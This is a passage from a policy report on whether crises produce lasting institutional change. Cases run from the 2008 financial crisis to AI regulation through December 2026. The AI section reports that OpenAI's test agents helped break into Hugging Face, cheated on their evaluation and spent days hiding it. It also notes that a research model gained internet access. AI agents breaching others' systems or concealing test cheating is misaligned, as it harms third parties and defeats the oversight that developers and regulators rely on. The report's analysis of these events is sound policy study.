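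Many of the studies also count as reform only the changes that economists tend to favour. Cutting tariffs raises a country's score, while nationalising a bank or restricting flows of capital lowers it. By this standard much of Franklin Roosevelt's New Deal, the American response to the Great Depression, would be a reversal of reform. None of the 19 studies in the 2018 review examined industrial policy, in which governments support chosen industries, though governments often use it in recessions. Fuest, Grundler and colleagues (2022) write that almost nothing was known about how governments had changed taxes after earlier crises, because comparable data were lacking. Easterly (2019), in *In Search of Reforms for Growth*, recalls that weak growth after the market reforms of the 1980s and 1990s led many people to doubt the value of the favoured reforms. A test of whether crises change institutions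 should count changes in both directions.

Reverse causation is a less serious problem for the newer studies. Liberalisation might cause crises, for example if newly freed banks lend recklessly. If so, markets would be unusually open just before a crisis. Saka and colleagues found the opposite, and even that difference disappeared when they allowed each country its own trend. Gokmen and colleagues found little sign that countries were already diverging in the five years before a crisis, except that scores for the movement of capital were lower three and four years beforehand. Their result for capital movement is therefore less secure than the one for banking.

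An average effect near zero can hide large effects in opposite directions. Pitlik and Wirth studied 123 countries from 1970 to 1999 and found the most liberalisation after deep recessions and the least after moderate ones. Countries without a crisis fell between the two, so a straight line through the three groups would miss the pattern. Campos, Hsiao and Nugent found such different results across regions that they questioned whether researchers should pool the regions. In 17 Latin American countries, Hallerberg and Scartascini found that debt crises made reform of budget rules more likely and banking crises made it less likely.

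### The crisis of 2008

The American investment bank Lehman Brothers failed on 15 September 2008, and governments around the world rescued other banks with public money. Scholars still disagree about how much the crisis changed. The political scientist Eric Helleiner called it "the status quo crisis" in the title of a 2014 book, because the main features of global financial governance survived. Daniel Drezner argued in *The System Worked*, published the same year, that international institutions had done well enough to prevent another Great Depression. Both views can be right, because institutions that perform well in a crisis are more likely to survive it.

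Governments and regulators created new rules and organisations after the 2008 financial crisis. In April 2009 the G20, a group of large economies, created the Financial Stability Board to coordinate national regulators. In July 2010 the United States passed the Dodd-Frank Act, which set up a regulator for consumer finance and gave officials new powers to close failing financial firms. Later that year central bankers and bank supervisors agreed on Basel III, an international standard for how much of their own money banks must have to absorb losses. It raised the minimum for the safest kind of capital from 2% of a bank's risk-weighted assets to 7%, including a new buffer.

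| Measure of change | After 2008 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| **National law** | Dodd-Frank passed within two years, and most of it was still in force in 2020 | Rapid and lasting change |
| **International standards** | Governments agreed on Basel III in 2010, but the main American and European rules took effect from 2014 | Lasting change, but too slow for the three-year test |
| **International organisations** | The Financial Stability Board replaced a weaker forum from 1999 and cannot bind its members | Small change |
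| **Largest American banks** | The four largest at the end of 2008 were still the four largest ten years later | Restoration |
| **The dollar's share of central banks' reserves** | About 64% in 2008 and 62% in 2018 | Restoration |
| **Openness of EU financial markets** | By 2015 it had fallen back to roughly its level in 2000 | Reversal of liberalisation |

Not all the banks survived. Of the five big American investment banks, Lehman failed, other banks bought two, and the remaining two accepted supervision by the Federal Reserve, the American central bank. The rescues also made some survivors larger, including JPMorgan Chase, which took over Bear Stearns and Washington Mutual. The dollar's position arguably became stronger, because foreign banks needed dollars and only the Federal Reserve could create them. It lent hundreds of billions to other central banks, and in 2013 it made these lending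 arrangements permanent with five of them.

Dodd-Frank meets this report's definition of rapid and lasting change, even though Congress weakened it in 2018 by exempting many medium-sized banks from its strictest supervision. But the 2008 financial crisis mostly changed the rules for those in power and left the same players in place. It led to a large change in how much capital banks hold but very little change in who controls global finance.

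Cross-country methods handle a case like this badly. The banking index that Gokmen and colleagues use rises when a country adopts Basel capital standards, but Saka and colleagues treat tighter bank supervision as a loss of openness, so the same kind of rule can count as reform in one study and reversal in the other. Difference-in-differences also removes changes that happened in all countries at once. Canada and Australia adopted Basel III without having had a banking crisis, so a comparison of countries with and without crises would attribute little or none of that change to the crisis. This may be one reason Saka and colleagues found no clear effect of crises within the EU, although openness there fell sharply after 2008. They themselves suggest that the sample was too small, or that EU membership and powerful banks limited the reversals.

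Mahmalat describes two explanations for why reform did not go further. Nouriel Roubini and Stephen Mihm argued that the rescue had worked too well, since unemployment on the scale of the 1930s would have produced much stronger demands for change. Allan Drazen suggested in 2009 that the crisis might have strengthened the financial lobby, because governments needed its expertise to design their response. That would be the opposite of what the war-of-attrition model predicts, since the financial lobby had the most to lose from reform.

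### What large samples add to single cases

Gokmen and colleagues found that the average democracy did not liberalise more after a crisis. India's reforms of 1991, which followed a payments crisis, were therefore unusual, and the crisis alone is a poor explanation for them. The explanation must include something India had and most other countries in crisis lacked, such as a reform plan that senior officials already supported.

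Large samples also give a starting estimate for cases whose outcome is still unknown. In 2009, when governments were buying up banks, an observer could have estimated from earlier banking crises that most of those banks would be private again within a decade. Such an estimate is reliable only to the extent that the new case resembles the old ones, and it will be poor for a kind of shock that the sample does not contain.

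Single cases remain better evidence than statistics about how decisions are made. For example, a score that rises in 1991 does not record Rao's doubts about the second devaluation. Statistics can show that reform often fails to follow a crisis, but finding out why usually requires studying the people who made the decisions.

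## Governments and AI, from ChatGPT to December 2026

OpenAI, an American AI company, released the chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. China had binding rules for such systems within nine months, and the European Union agreed on its own rules in just over a year. In 2025 the United States cancelled most of its response, and the European Union began to postpone part of its AI law.

A second shock came in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's computers. By early December this had led to investigations, lawsuits, new company rules and several bills, but no federal law. Unlike the earlier cases in this report, this one does not yet have a known outcome.

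### The response to ChatGPT

The fastest binding response came from China, where OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT. The country's internet regulator published draft rules on generative AI in April 2023 and put the final version into force on 15 August. The rules require companies to keep their systems' output in line with "core socialist values", and many services offered to the public must pass a security assessment. The regulator already controlled what Chinese websites could publish, so the rules extended an existing power to generative AI.

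The European Commission proposed an AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT. The proposal sorted uses of AI by risk and had no rules for general-purpose models, which can do many tasks. National governments were discussing such models by late 2021, and the position they adopted six days after ChatGPT's release mentioned them. The European Parliament proposed much more extensive rules for them in June 2023. France, Germany and Italy objected to binding rules for these models that November, but negotiators agreed on them in December.

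Under the Act, providers of general-purpose models must document them and publish a summary of their training data. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations poses a "systemic risk". The provider of such a model must also test it for serious dangers, reduce them and report serious incidents. These duties began in August 2025. A year later, the Commission gained the power to fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

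Europe would probably have had an AI Act without ChatGPT. The chatbot mainly affected the Act's rules on general-purpose models, and even there it strengthened an idea already under discussion.

In the United States, President Joe Biden relied on existing powers. In July 2023 seven companies promised the White House that they would test their models for safety. On 30 October Biden issued an executive order that used a 1950 law to make developers report their safety tests to the government if they trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations. In 2024 a Senate working group recommended that the country spend at least $32 billion over three years on AI and safeguards, but Congress did little to follow up, according to ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026).

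Two days after Biden's order, Britain opened the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the EU signed a nonbinding declaration that the most advanced AI could do catastrophic harm. Britain and the United States also announced AI safety institutes to test advanced models, but neither institute could compel a company to hand over a model.

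### The retreat of 2025

Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, hours after becoming president, ending the reporting duty it had imposed. The order had lasted less than 15 months. In February the United States and Britain declined to sign the declaration at the next major AI summit, in Paris.

The safety institutes survived under new names. Britain's became the AI Security Institute, and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Congress has still not passed a law establishing the American centre. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the House Science Committee advanced a bill to do so, by the California Republican Jay Obernolte, on 25 June 2026.

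Congress had passed no general AI law, so states wrote their own. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. That September California enacted a law that requires the largest developers to publish safety plans and report critical incidents within 15 days. On 11 December Trump tried to curb state AI laws without Congress, ordering the Justice Department to challenge them in court and threatening to withhold some broadband funds from states that had them.

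An executive order cannot repeal a state law, and New York's governor signed an AI safety law later the same month. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the patchwork of state rules to continue even after the November 2026 midterms.

Europe's retreat was narrower. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the rules due to apply in August 2026 to high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring and credit scoring. These rules made up much of the original 2021 plan. In May 2026 negotiators for Parliament and the national governments agreed to delay them until December 2027, and until August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The agreement left in force the duties on general-purpose models, the part of the Act that ChatGPT influenced most.

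### Government control over releases

In June 2026 Trump issued an executive order calling for a "voluntary framework" that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before their release. By its terms, the order created no licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) recounts these events.

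For 19 days, the US government kept a company's best models off the market without a vote in Congress. Judged by who makes the decisions, this was probably the largest change in American AI policy since 2022. The break-in at Hugging Face can't explain it, because that happened later.

But authority that rests on a president's choices can disappear quickly, as Biden's order did. It is also hard for outsiders to judge. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about the testing framework.

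### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of its AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. Chris Painter, the president of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, later told the Senate that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents. He said about 1,200 of them joined a shared message board and about 700 helped break into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports his testimony that the agents had also found ways to cheat on the test and spent days trying to hide the cheating.

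OpenAI disclosed the break-in on 21 July. Like Soviet officials after Chernobyl, it knew about the event before the public did. It published its investigation in late August. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican who chairs a Senate subcommittee on disaster management, called the company's handling of the test "reckless" because it had not acted more drastically once its researchers knew that the agents were out of control. He also complained that the report left out important details (Solender and Curi, 2026, *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach*).

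Hawley opened an inquiry on 10 September and gave OpenAI until 1 October to answer 16 questions. The same day, Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat, asked OpenAI to give federal cybersecurity agencies the information they need to assess its models. OpenAI replied that it had already investigated extensively and published a detailed report.

These demands came seven weeks after the disclosure but only two days after Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, announced he was resigning because he thought AI companies were behaving irresponsibly. Hawley's letter cited warnings from Anthropic researchers that AI might kill everyone. It's hard to say how much of the September activity the break-in caused. Staff warnings might have provoked some of it anyway, though they would have been easier to dismiss without a recent example.

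At Hawley's hearing on 30 September, Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety group Apollo Research, told senators, "These are our warning shots." In this sense, a warning shot is an event that makes larger dangers believable while there is still time to act. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had declined an invitation to appear.

The senators disagreed about China. Joni Ernst, an Iowa Republican, argued that China would not pause if the United States did, and Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, worried about falling behind a rival without similar limits. Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, doubted that a government that tightly restricts the internet would let AI agents operate without controls. The argument about competition with China had supporters in both parties, which makes it a stronger obstacle to regulation than an ordinary party dispute.

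### The bills in Congress

By mid-September, members of Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills, according to *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026). The table lists the proposals closest to the events of 2026, none of which had become law by early December.

| Proposal | What it would do | Latest stage |
|---|---|---|
| **AI Kill Switch Act** | Let the Department of Homeland Security order a powerful AI system to slow down or stop | Introduced on 23 July; in the House Homeland Security Committee |
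| **FRONTIER Act** | Require independent audits, risk plans and incident reports from leading developers | Introduced on 23 July; a sponsor outlined changes on 19 November, but no new text has followed |
| **Stop Rogue AI Act** | Create security standards for AI agents, voluntary for most organisations | Introduced in the House on 3 September |
| **Senator Mark Warner's bill on agents** | Have the Federal Trade Commission set up independent bodies to vet companies that sell AI agents | Introduced in the Senate by early September |
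| **Sanders and Casar's bill** | Ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced development until a regulator has set safety rules | Announced in September; Bernie Sanders was still calling for both measures after the midterms |
| **Bill on the Center for AI Standards and Innovation** | Put the existing centre into law and authorise its funding | House Science Committee advanced it on 25 June |

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI's disclosure. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) sets out its terms. The bill covers a system only if the computing used to train it cost more than $100 million. If an operator offers the system to others, the operator must also have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. Companies would have to report incidents within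 15 days and could pay up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order.

The bill might not have applied to the break-in. It covers systems that a company offers to others and excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing". The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking part in a test and used a model OpenAI had not released. The bill's sponsors probably had a different kind of accident in mind.

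Another difficulty is that the bill would give the Trump administration the power to shut down a model, as Stan (2026) points out in *US bill would let DHS shut down 'rogue' AI models*. Some Democrats who want a kill switch may not want this administration to control it, especially after the withdrawal of Anthropic's models in June.

The FRONTIER Act is broader and also began before the break-in. Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, developed it from a draft they had published in June. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that the draft would have overridden state AI rules for three years. The new bill would impose stricter duties on larger developers and set uniform national rules on audits, incident reports and catastrophic risk, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national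 rules for advanced AI* (2026).

The break-in did influence the debate over the bill. In August, Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, wanted a committee to take up the bill in September and add rules on containing models (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*).

The main dispute is over how far the bill should limit state laws. As introduced, it would stop states from adding new duties in the areas it covers. In November Trahan proposed overriding only weaker state laws, so that federal rules would be a minimum. Lieu also rejects any bill that makes the federal rules a maximum, and is drafting his own bill on testing and audits.

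The Stop Rogue AI Act would require much less of companies. The National Institute of Standards and Technology would have a year to write standards for identifying agents on a network and recording what they do. Federal contractors would face pressure to meet them when bidding for new work, but most other organisations could ignore them. *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (Sabin, 2026) reports that several technology companies and trade groups support the bill. Their support is unsurprising, since a company that sells security software may profit from the standards and loses little if others don't adopt them.

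### The White House, the companies and the courts

In the same week that the Stop Rogue AI Act appeared, American officials urged the other G20 members to take a hands-off approach to AI. Trump called the fear that AI will destroy humanity a "hoax" on 14 September, according to the Associated Press. Reuters reported that by early November he was saying "I don't mind guardrails", but on 19 November Bloomberg quoted him telling foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation". These statements suggest that he shifted his view on whether AI is dangerous, but hardly at all on whether the law should restrict it.

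His administration took a similar approach that autumn. In late September AI executives met Trump at the White House and, he said, signed a voluntary accord under which the industry would in effect regulate itself. On 4 October he announced a task force, the "Super Intelligence Force", led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. According to the Associated Press's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), the task force will coordinate federal work on AI, consult companies and the public, and report to Trump and his chief of staff. The announcement gave it no power to make rules.

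OpenAI changed its practices more than the government changed the rules. On 18 August it announced a two-week pause in some training, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules*. From 20 September to 1 October it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models because a research model had gained limited internet access.

OpenAI described its new rules in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). Its most advanced training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. Before a model moves from research to use by staff, and again before release, the company requires a written argument, backed by evidence, that the model is safe. Reuters reported in September that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model planned for October, after it fell short in safety tests.

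These measures were expensive for a company competing with Anthropic and Google, so they were more than publicity. But they bind only OpenAI, which can change them. The September accord might grow into something like the nuclear industry's self-policing after Three Mile Island, but the AI industry would first need inspectors whom the companies cannot refuse.

Two lawsuits could create binding obligations without action by Congress. On 29 September the group Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology asked a California court to bar OpenAI and its agents from entering other people's computers without permission. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit". The Los Angeles Times reported that California sued the company on 16 November, alleging that it had endangered the public by building AI without adequate safeguards. A ruling against OpenAI could affect the whole industry, because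 other companies would expect to face the same claims. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told Hawley's hearing that existing law might cover such cases, but he wanted new legislation and feared years of confusing rulings without it.

### China's plan for legislation

China's economic planning agency said on 3 November that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for every stage of an AI system's life, according to the Chinese outlet ifeng. The Communist Party's theory journal, Qiushi, warned the same month that advanced models already showed signs of escaping human control.

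The plan is a statement of intent. China's cabinet listed an AI law in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024, then dropped it in 2025. But Chinese officials can act quickly through regulations, as they did in 2023, so the lack of a general law doesn't show how much control they have. The plan also weakens the claim that China would not adopt limits comparable to American ones, though only published rules would disprove it.

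### What is binding so far

The measures differ most in who could undo them.

| Type of measure | Position in early December 2026 | Who could undo it |
|---|---|---|
| **Binding law** | EU rules on general-purpose models; California's safety law; China's rules on generative AI | Legislatures, regulators or courts |
| **Executive discretion** | Early government access to American models; the use of export controls against a release; the presidential task force | The president |
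| **Company practice** | OpenAI's limits on training, its halt system and its safety reviews; the voluntary accord | The companies |
| **Proposals** | The bills in Congress; China's plan for legislation | Not in force |

Everything in the first row dates from before the break-in. The events of July have so far changed how one company works and what politicians propose, but not the law.

The EU's rules on general-purpose models are the best candidate for rapid change after ChatGPT. They became law within 21 months of ChatGPT's release, and the duties applied within three years, although the power to fine came later. They cannot count as lasting until 2034 at the earliest. Biden's order also came quickly, but its repeal restored the earlier position. Companies were again free to decide whether to report their tests, until the executive branch took a stronger role in June 2026.

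### The case that a critical juncture has opened

The best argument that 2026 is a critical juncture is that control of Congress changed soon after the shock. Democrats won both chambers in November and take over on 3 January 2027. According to Senator Hickenlooper's office (2026), they could hold up to 56 of the 100 Senate seats. House Democrats elected Lieu, the sponsor of the Kill Switch Act, to their fourth-highest post.

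Chuck Schumer and Van Hollen, who are competing to lead the Senate Democrats, are also under pressure to act. In a letter of 19 November, Senator John Hickenlooper of Colorado told them that the Senate was moving too slowly. He asked for a plan ready on the first day and suggested a special committee on AI. He also wanted the Senate to consider banning recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop more capable AI without human direction. Van Hollen answered with a plan for mandatory independent testing, legal liability for developers and a joint committee of both chambers (Giella, 2026, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan*).

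Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) cites a Quinnipiac poll in which 91% of Americans wanted safety guardrails for AI and 74% did not trust the leaders of AI companies. More than half expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives. The article also describes the technology industry as increasingly accepting of regulation.

Investors may also expect stricter rules. Smith links the new Congress to a $2.5 trillion fall in technology shares in the days after the midterms. The fall could have had many causes, so it is weak evidence about AI law in particular.

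The American elections might open the way to reform, as England's did in 1831 after the Swing riots, but it is unclear whether AI helped the Democrats win. Sanders told CNN that AI had become a major campaign issue across the country, while Smith writes that it was rarely the headline issue. If people voted mostly on other issues, the new majority has a chance to regulate AI but less of a mandate to do so.

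### The case that this is a near miss

On the other reading, the United States passed up a chance to change its rules in the second half of 2026. In mid-September, McDaniel's *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (2026) reported that members of Congress were more willing to regulate AI but had no quick way to do so. Two weeks later, the only measure that looked likely to pass before the elections was a weak one on electricity costs, according to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026).

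The elections left the most important veto player, President Trump, in office until January 2029. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, so 56 Democrats would need at least four Republicans. Overriding a presidential veto takes two-thirds of those voting in each chamber. If every senator voted, the Democrats would need 11 Republicans, and they would need many more in the House.

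The poll figures are also less helpful to reformers than they look, because "guardrails" can mean Sanders's ban on superintelligence, Obernolte's audits or the voluntary promises that Trump prefers. Congress cannot choose among these using a question that 91% of people answer the same way.

Disagreement over state laws could block a federal bill even if both parties want one. Lieu wants Congress to pass the Kill Switch Act in the "lame duck" session, the weeks before the new Congress meets. But on the FRONTIER Act, Democrats who want to protect state laws have little reason to compromise in December when they will have more votes in January. Companies that want a single national rule can also wait, because they expect Trump to veto anything much stricter. This resembles the war of attrition described earlier.

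The new majority may find it easier to investigate than to legislate, because a subpoena needs no presidential signature. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) lists what members plan to pursue. Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become speaker of the House, has promised a quick and wide-ranging inquiry into the chipmaker Nvidia and the Commerce Department. Inquiries can produce the evidence that a later law needs, as the Kemeny report did for nuclear regulation, but they can also take up months in which Congress might have passed a law.

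### Weighing the two readings

The near-miss reading fits July to November, when large changes were under discussion but Congress made none. It is too early to apply that reading to the whole episode. Governments agreed on two treaties within five months of Chernobyl, but the Reform Act passed 19 months after the riots peaked, and Dodd-Frank passed 22 months after Lehman Brothers fell. Early December 2026 is less than five months after the break-in, so inaction so far is weak evidence of what will happen by July 2029, when the three-year test ends.

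In Soifer's terms, the break-in and the elections have loosened the usual limits on change, though less than if the presidency had also changed hands. The productive condition is weaker, because Congress has several texts ready but has not agreed whether federal officials, state governments or independent auditors should hold the main power. The Associated Press' *Senator proposes select committee on AI* (2026) reported on 20 November that Senate Democrats were still debating how best to set guardrails quickly.

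Some of the evidence needed to choose between the readings does not exist yet. OpenAI's new rules have not been in force while a rival was clearly ahead and OpenAI was losing customers because of safety. Andy Kim, the senior Democrat on Hawley's subcommittee, pointed out that companies may never report many incidents with AI agents, so nobody knows whether the break-in was exceptional. Congress has not sent Trump a strict AI bill, so he has not had to decide whether to sign one.

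## Conditions that separate lasting change from restoration

The table compares sixteen episodes with known outcomes and two in AI policy with outcomes still unknown. "Refusal costly" means costly to the people who could have said no. The speed column measures time from the shock or, where a new government took over, from the takeover. Many entries are judgement calls, especially those marked "partly".

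| Episode | Veto players weakened beforehand | Plan ready | State capacity | Refusal costly | New beneficiaries able to defend it | Speed | Ten years later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **England, 1811–16** | No | No | Yes | No | No | No change | Old rules in force |
| **England, 1830–32** | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Under 2 years | In force |
| **China from 1861** | No | Partly | No | Partly | No | No rapid change | Old order in place |
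| **China, 1901** | Partly | Yes | No | Yes | No | About 1 year | Dynasty collapsing |
| **Japan, 1868** | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes | New rulers at once, main reforms in 1–5 years | In force |
| **Baruch Plan, 1946** | No | Yes | No | No | No | Never adopted | No such controls |
| **US Atomic Energy Act, 1946** | No | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | 1 year | In force, amended |
| **Treaties after Chernobyl** | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | 5 months | In force |
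| **Global response to Fukushima** | No | Partly | Yes | No | No | No binding rule | No binding rule |
| **Germany's reactors, 2011** | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Under 4 months | In force |
| **Japan's reactors, 2011** | No | Partly | Yes | No | No | Shutdown without a closure law | Restarting, under a new regulator |
| **India, 1966** | No | Partly | Yes | Yes | No | Under 1 year | Tighter controls than before |
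| **India, 1991** | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 5 weeks | In force, extended |
| **Belarus, 1991** | No | No | Yes | Partly | No | Slow and partial | State control restored |
| **Russia, 1992** | Partly | Partly | No | Yes | Yes | 2 months | In force, unfinished |
| **Poland, 1990** | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 4 months | Largely in force |
| **EU rules on general-purpose AI** | No | Yes | Partly | Partly | Unknown | 21 months | Undecided until 2034 |
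| **US response to the 2026 break-in** | Partly | Partly | Partly | Unknown | Unknown | No federal law yet | Undecided |

India is the cleanest comparison because the country and the ruling party were the same in 1966 and 1991. Refusing to act would have had serious consequences both times, so those consequences cannot explain why only the 1991 reforms lasted. By 1991 the reform plan was better developed and protected firms were in a weaker position, and other firms soon stood to gain from the reforms.

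Germany and Japan both had capable governments when they responded to the 2011 Fukushima accident, but Germany also had an earlier law for closing its nuclear plants and a party that could take votes from ministers who refused to close them. The international responses to Chernobyl and Fukushima both relied on the International Atomic Energy Agency, but after Fukushima governments lost little by rejecting binding rules.

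The Atomic Energy Act and the Baruch Plan both started from detailed texts, and the people who could block them were still in power. Congress already wanted a law, but Stalin did not want the plan and could refuse it without losing much.

England in 1811 and England in 1830 differ in every condition except state capacity, as do Belarus and Poland, so neither pair can isolate a cause. Russia is more informative because free prices and private ownership survived there even though the government was too weak to enforce a complete programme. China's court in 1901 was also weak, and the provincial assemblies it created turned against it, whereas Japan's new rulers had found work for many of the samurai who might have fought them.

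### Fast adoption

Ten of the sixteen episodes produced rapid change. In all ten, at least part of a plan existed and refusing had some bad consequences. Four of the other six also had at least part of a plan, so a plan may be necessary for rapid change, but it doesn't predict it well by itself. The consequences of refusing are a better predictor, since they were clearly severe in nine of the ten rapid changes and in none of the other six episodes.

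Veto players had lost at least some power in eight of the ten rapid changes and in none of the other six. This pattern is partly true by definition, because a change cannot pass unless everyone able to stop it gives way. A loss of power is more useful as evidence when it came before the change, as the fall of the shogunate did. The Atomic Energy Act and India's 1966 devaluation went ahead without such a loss, so losing power beforehand helps but isn't essential.

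Covid is another reason for caution about explanations based on veto players. *Policymaking in times of crisis* (Baumgartner and Chaqués Bonafont, 2025) describes a study of 80 countries by Shafi and Mallinson, who expected policy to change more erratically in countries with federal systems or many parties but found similar bursts of change everywhere. Federal countries had higher death rates, which suggests that divided power made policies harder to carry out. But many Covid measures were temporary, and people may accept a rushed decision for a few months that they would resist if it were permanent.

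State capacity does not separate the two groups. It was clearly present in seven of the ten rapid changes and four of the other six. A strong state can keep things as they are, as England's did against the Luddites.

### Survival

Eight of the ten rapid changes were still largely in force ten years later. India reversed the looser controls of 1966, and the Qing dynasty was collapsing ten years after its reforms began, although its abolition of the civil service examinations was permanent. All eight lasting changes, but neither of the other two, had beneficiaries with at least some power to defend them. No other column in the table separates the two groups as clearly.

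Beneficiaries can also preserve a bad arrangement. In Russia, some of the people best able to defend the reforms profited from leaving them unfinished. Even powerful beneficiaries cannot always make a change last. German energy companies gained from the 2010 extension of their reactors' lives, but the government cancelled it within a year.

Methods that speed up adoption can make a change easier to reverse. A handful of people can devalue a currency in secret, and a president can sign an executive order alone, as Biden did on AI in 2023, but few others then have a stake in the result. Poland's reform team was also small, but its reforms lasted partly because thousands of new businesses came to depend on them.

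### The size of the shock

The largest shocks did not reliably produce the largest changes. The Fukushima accident devastated part of Japan, but it was Germany that permanently closed its reactors. The Three Mile Island accident harmed almost nobody but quickly changed American nuclear regulation. India's two governments of 1991 faced much the same shortage of foreign currency, but only the second carried out major reforms.

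Capano, Mastroianni and Profeti (2026), in *Unpacking the multidimensional relationship between crisis and policy change*, offer some evidence that the size of a crisis does matter. In the 86 studies they reviewed, major changes most often followed economic and financial crises. They take this as support for the idea that large disruptions across many sectors create the strongest pressure for reform. But Covid disrupted almost every sector, and they link health crises, including Covid, mostly to minor changes in the policy process. They also selected studies that examined how crises relate to change, so their sample cannot show how often a large crisis led to no change.

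The size of a shock probably matters because it affects how much people in power lose by refusing to change. That loss depends on who is hurt, and a shock can do enormous harm while people in power lose very little.

### How an old elite can survive new rules

A reform can stay in force while the people who benefited before it continue to benefit. *Persistence of Power, Elites, and Institutions* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2008) explains this by distinguishing formal power, which comes from laws and constitutions, from informal power, which comes from wealth, weapons or organisation. An elite that loses formal power can compensate by spending more on lobbying, bribery or intimidation.

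In their model, an elite of M people faces a much larger number of citizens. Each member of the elite spends u on informal power, and each unit of spending buys φ units of power. The citizens' power is v, which varies unpredictably with how well they organise, plus a bonus η if the country is a democracy. In a democracy, the elite controls the economy whenever

φMu ≥ v + η

Without democracy, η drops out. The winners choose this year's economic rules and next year's political system. For example, landowners might choose rules that hold down wages. In the model, citizens spend nothing to win, because each would get only a small share of the gain. The elite has few members, so each has a lot to gain.

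Each member of the elite keeps spending until another unit would bring in no more than it costs. Control of the economy is worth the same to the elite in either system, so its members spend just enough extra in a democracy to cancel the citizens' bonus:

extra spending per person = η / (φM)

Suppose the elite consists of 100 people, each unit of spending buys one unit of power, and democracy gives citizens 50 extra units of power. Each member of the elite then spends an extra half unit. This adds 50 units to the elite's power, so it is exactly as likely to control the economy as it was before democracy.

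Making democracy slightly stronger can leave citizens worse off. When democracy gives citizens a larger advantage in the contest for power, the elite has more to lose from it, so its members spend more to avoid it and are more likely to gain control. But if the advantage is so large that the elite would be certain to lose if it spent nothing, its members may give up, and democracy can become permanent.

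The main example is the American South. After the Civil War, former slaves gained their freedom and the vote, but landowners kept their plantations and a low-paid workforce by taking the vote away from Black workers, restricting their movement and using violence. More effective reforms took almost another hundred years. Acemoglu and Robinson contrast this with England's Glorious Revolution of 1688, which strengthened Parliament and also abolished trading monopolies. Changing political and economic rules together leaves an elite with less power and less reason to fight for it.

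The elite exactly offsets its loss only under convenient assumptions. If each extra unit of informal power takes more resources than the last, the elite recovers only part of what it lost. Another assumption is that the elite stays the same. Acemoglu and Robinson acknowledge that in Bolivia, Mexico and much of Africa after independence, new rulers replaced the old ones and copied their worst practices. The model fits Belarus, where power moved to a new presidency, less well than it fits the Soviet factory managers who came to control private firms.

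### How emergency powers survive an emergency

The economist Robert Higgs is known for the idea of a ratchet, in which governments take on new powers in a crisis and later give up many of them, but keep more than they would have had without the crisis. In *The Political Economy of Crisis Opportunism*, Higgs (2009) explains that some emergency agencies and laws remain, court rulings from the crisis become precedents for normal times, and the public gets used to a government that does more. He attributes much of this to opportunists, inside and outside government, who use an emergency to advance their own plans.

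Writing on Econlib, Higgs gives the example of New York City's rent controls, which date from the Second World War. In *War and the growth of government*, O'Reilly and Powell (2015) studied every war from 1965 to 2010 and found that wars permanently widened the scope of regulation but had no systematic effect on the size of government. In *Crisis, Ideology, and Interventionist Policy Ratchets*, Bjørnskov and Rode (2019) studied growth crises in 69 countries between 1975 and 2015 and found that some crisis policies tended to become permanent whichever side governed next.

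Sweden is the usual counterexample. The economist Tyler Cowen, quoted in Econlib (2014), points out that it stayed out of both world wars and had a fairly mild depression in the 1930s, yet has one of the largest governments in the developed world. Higgs himself cites figures showing that Swedish government spending rose from 31% of national output in 1960, slightly less than in Britain, France and Germany, to 60% in 1980, far more than in any of them.

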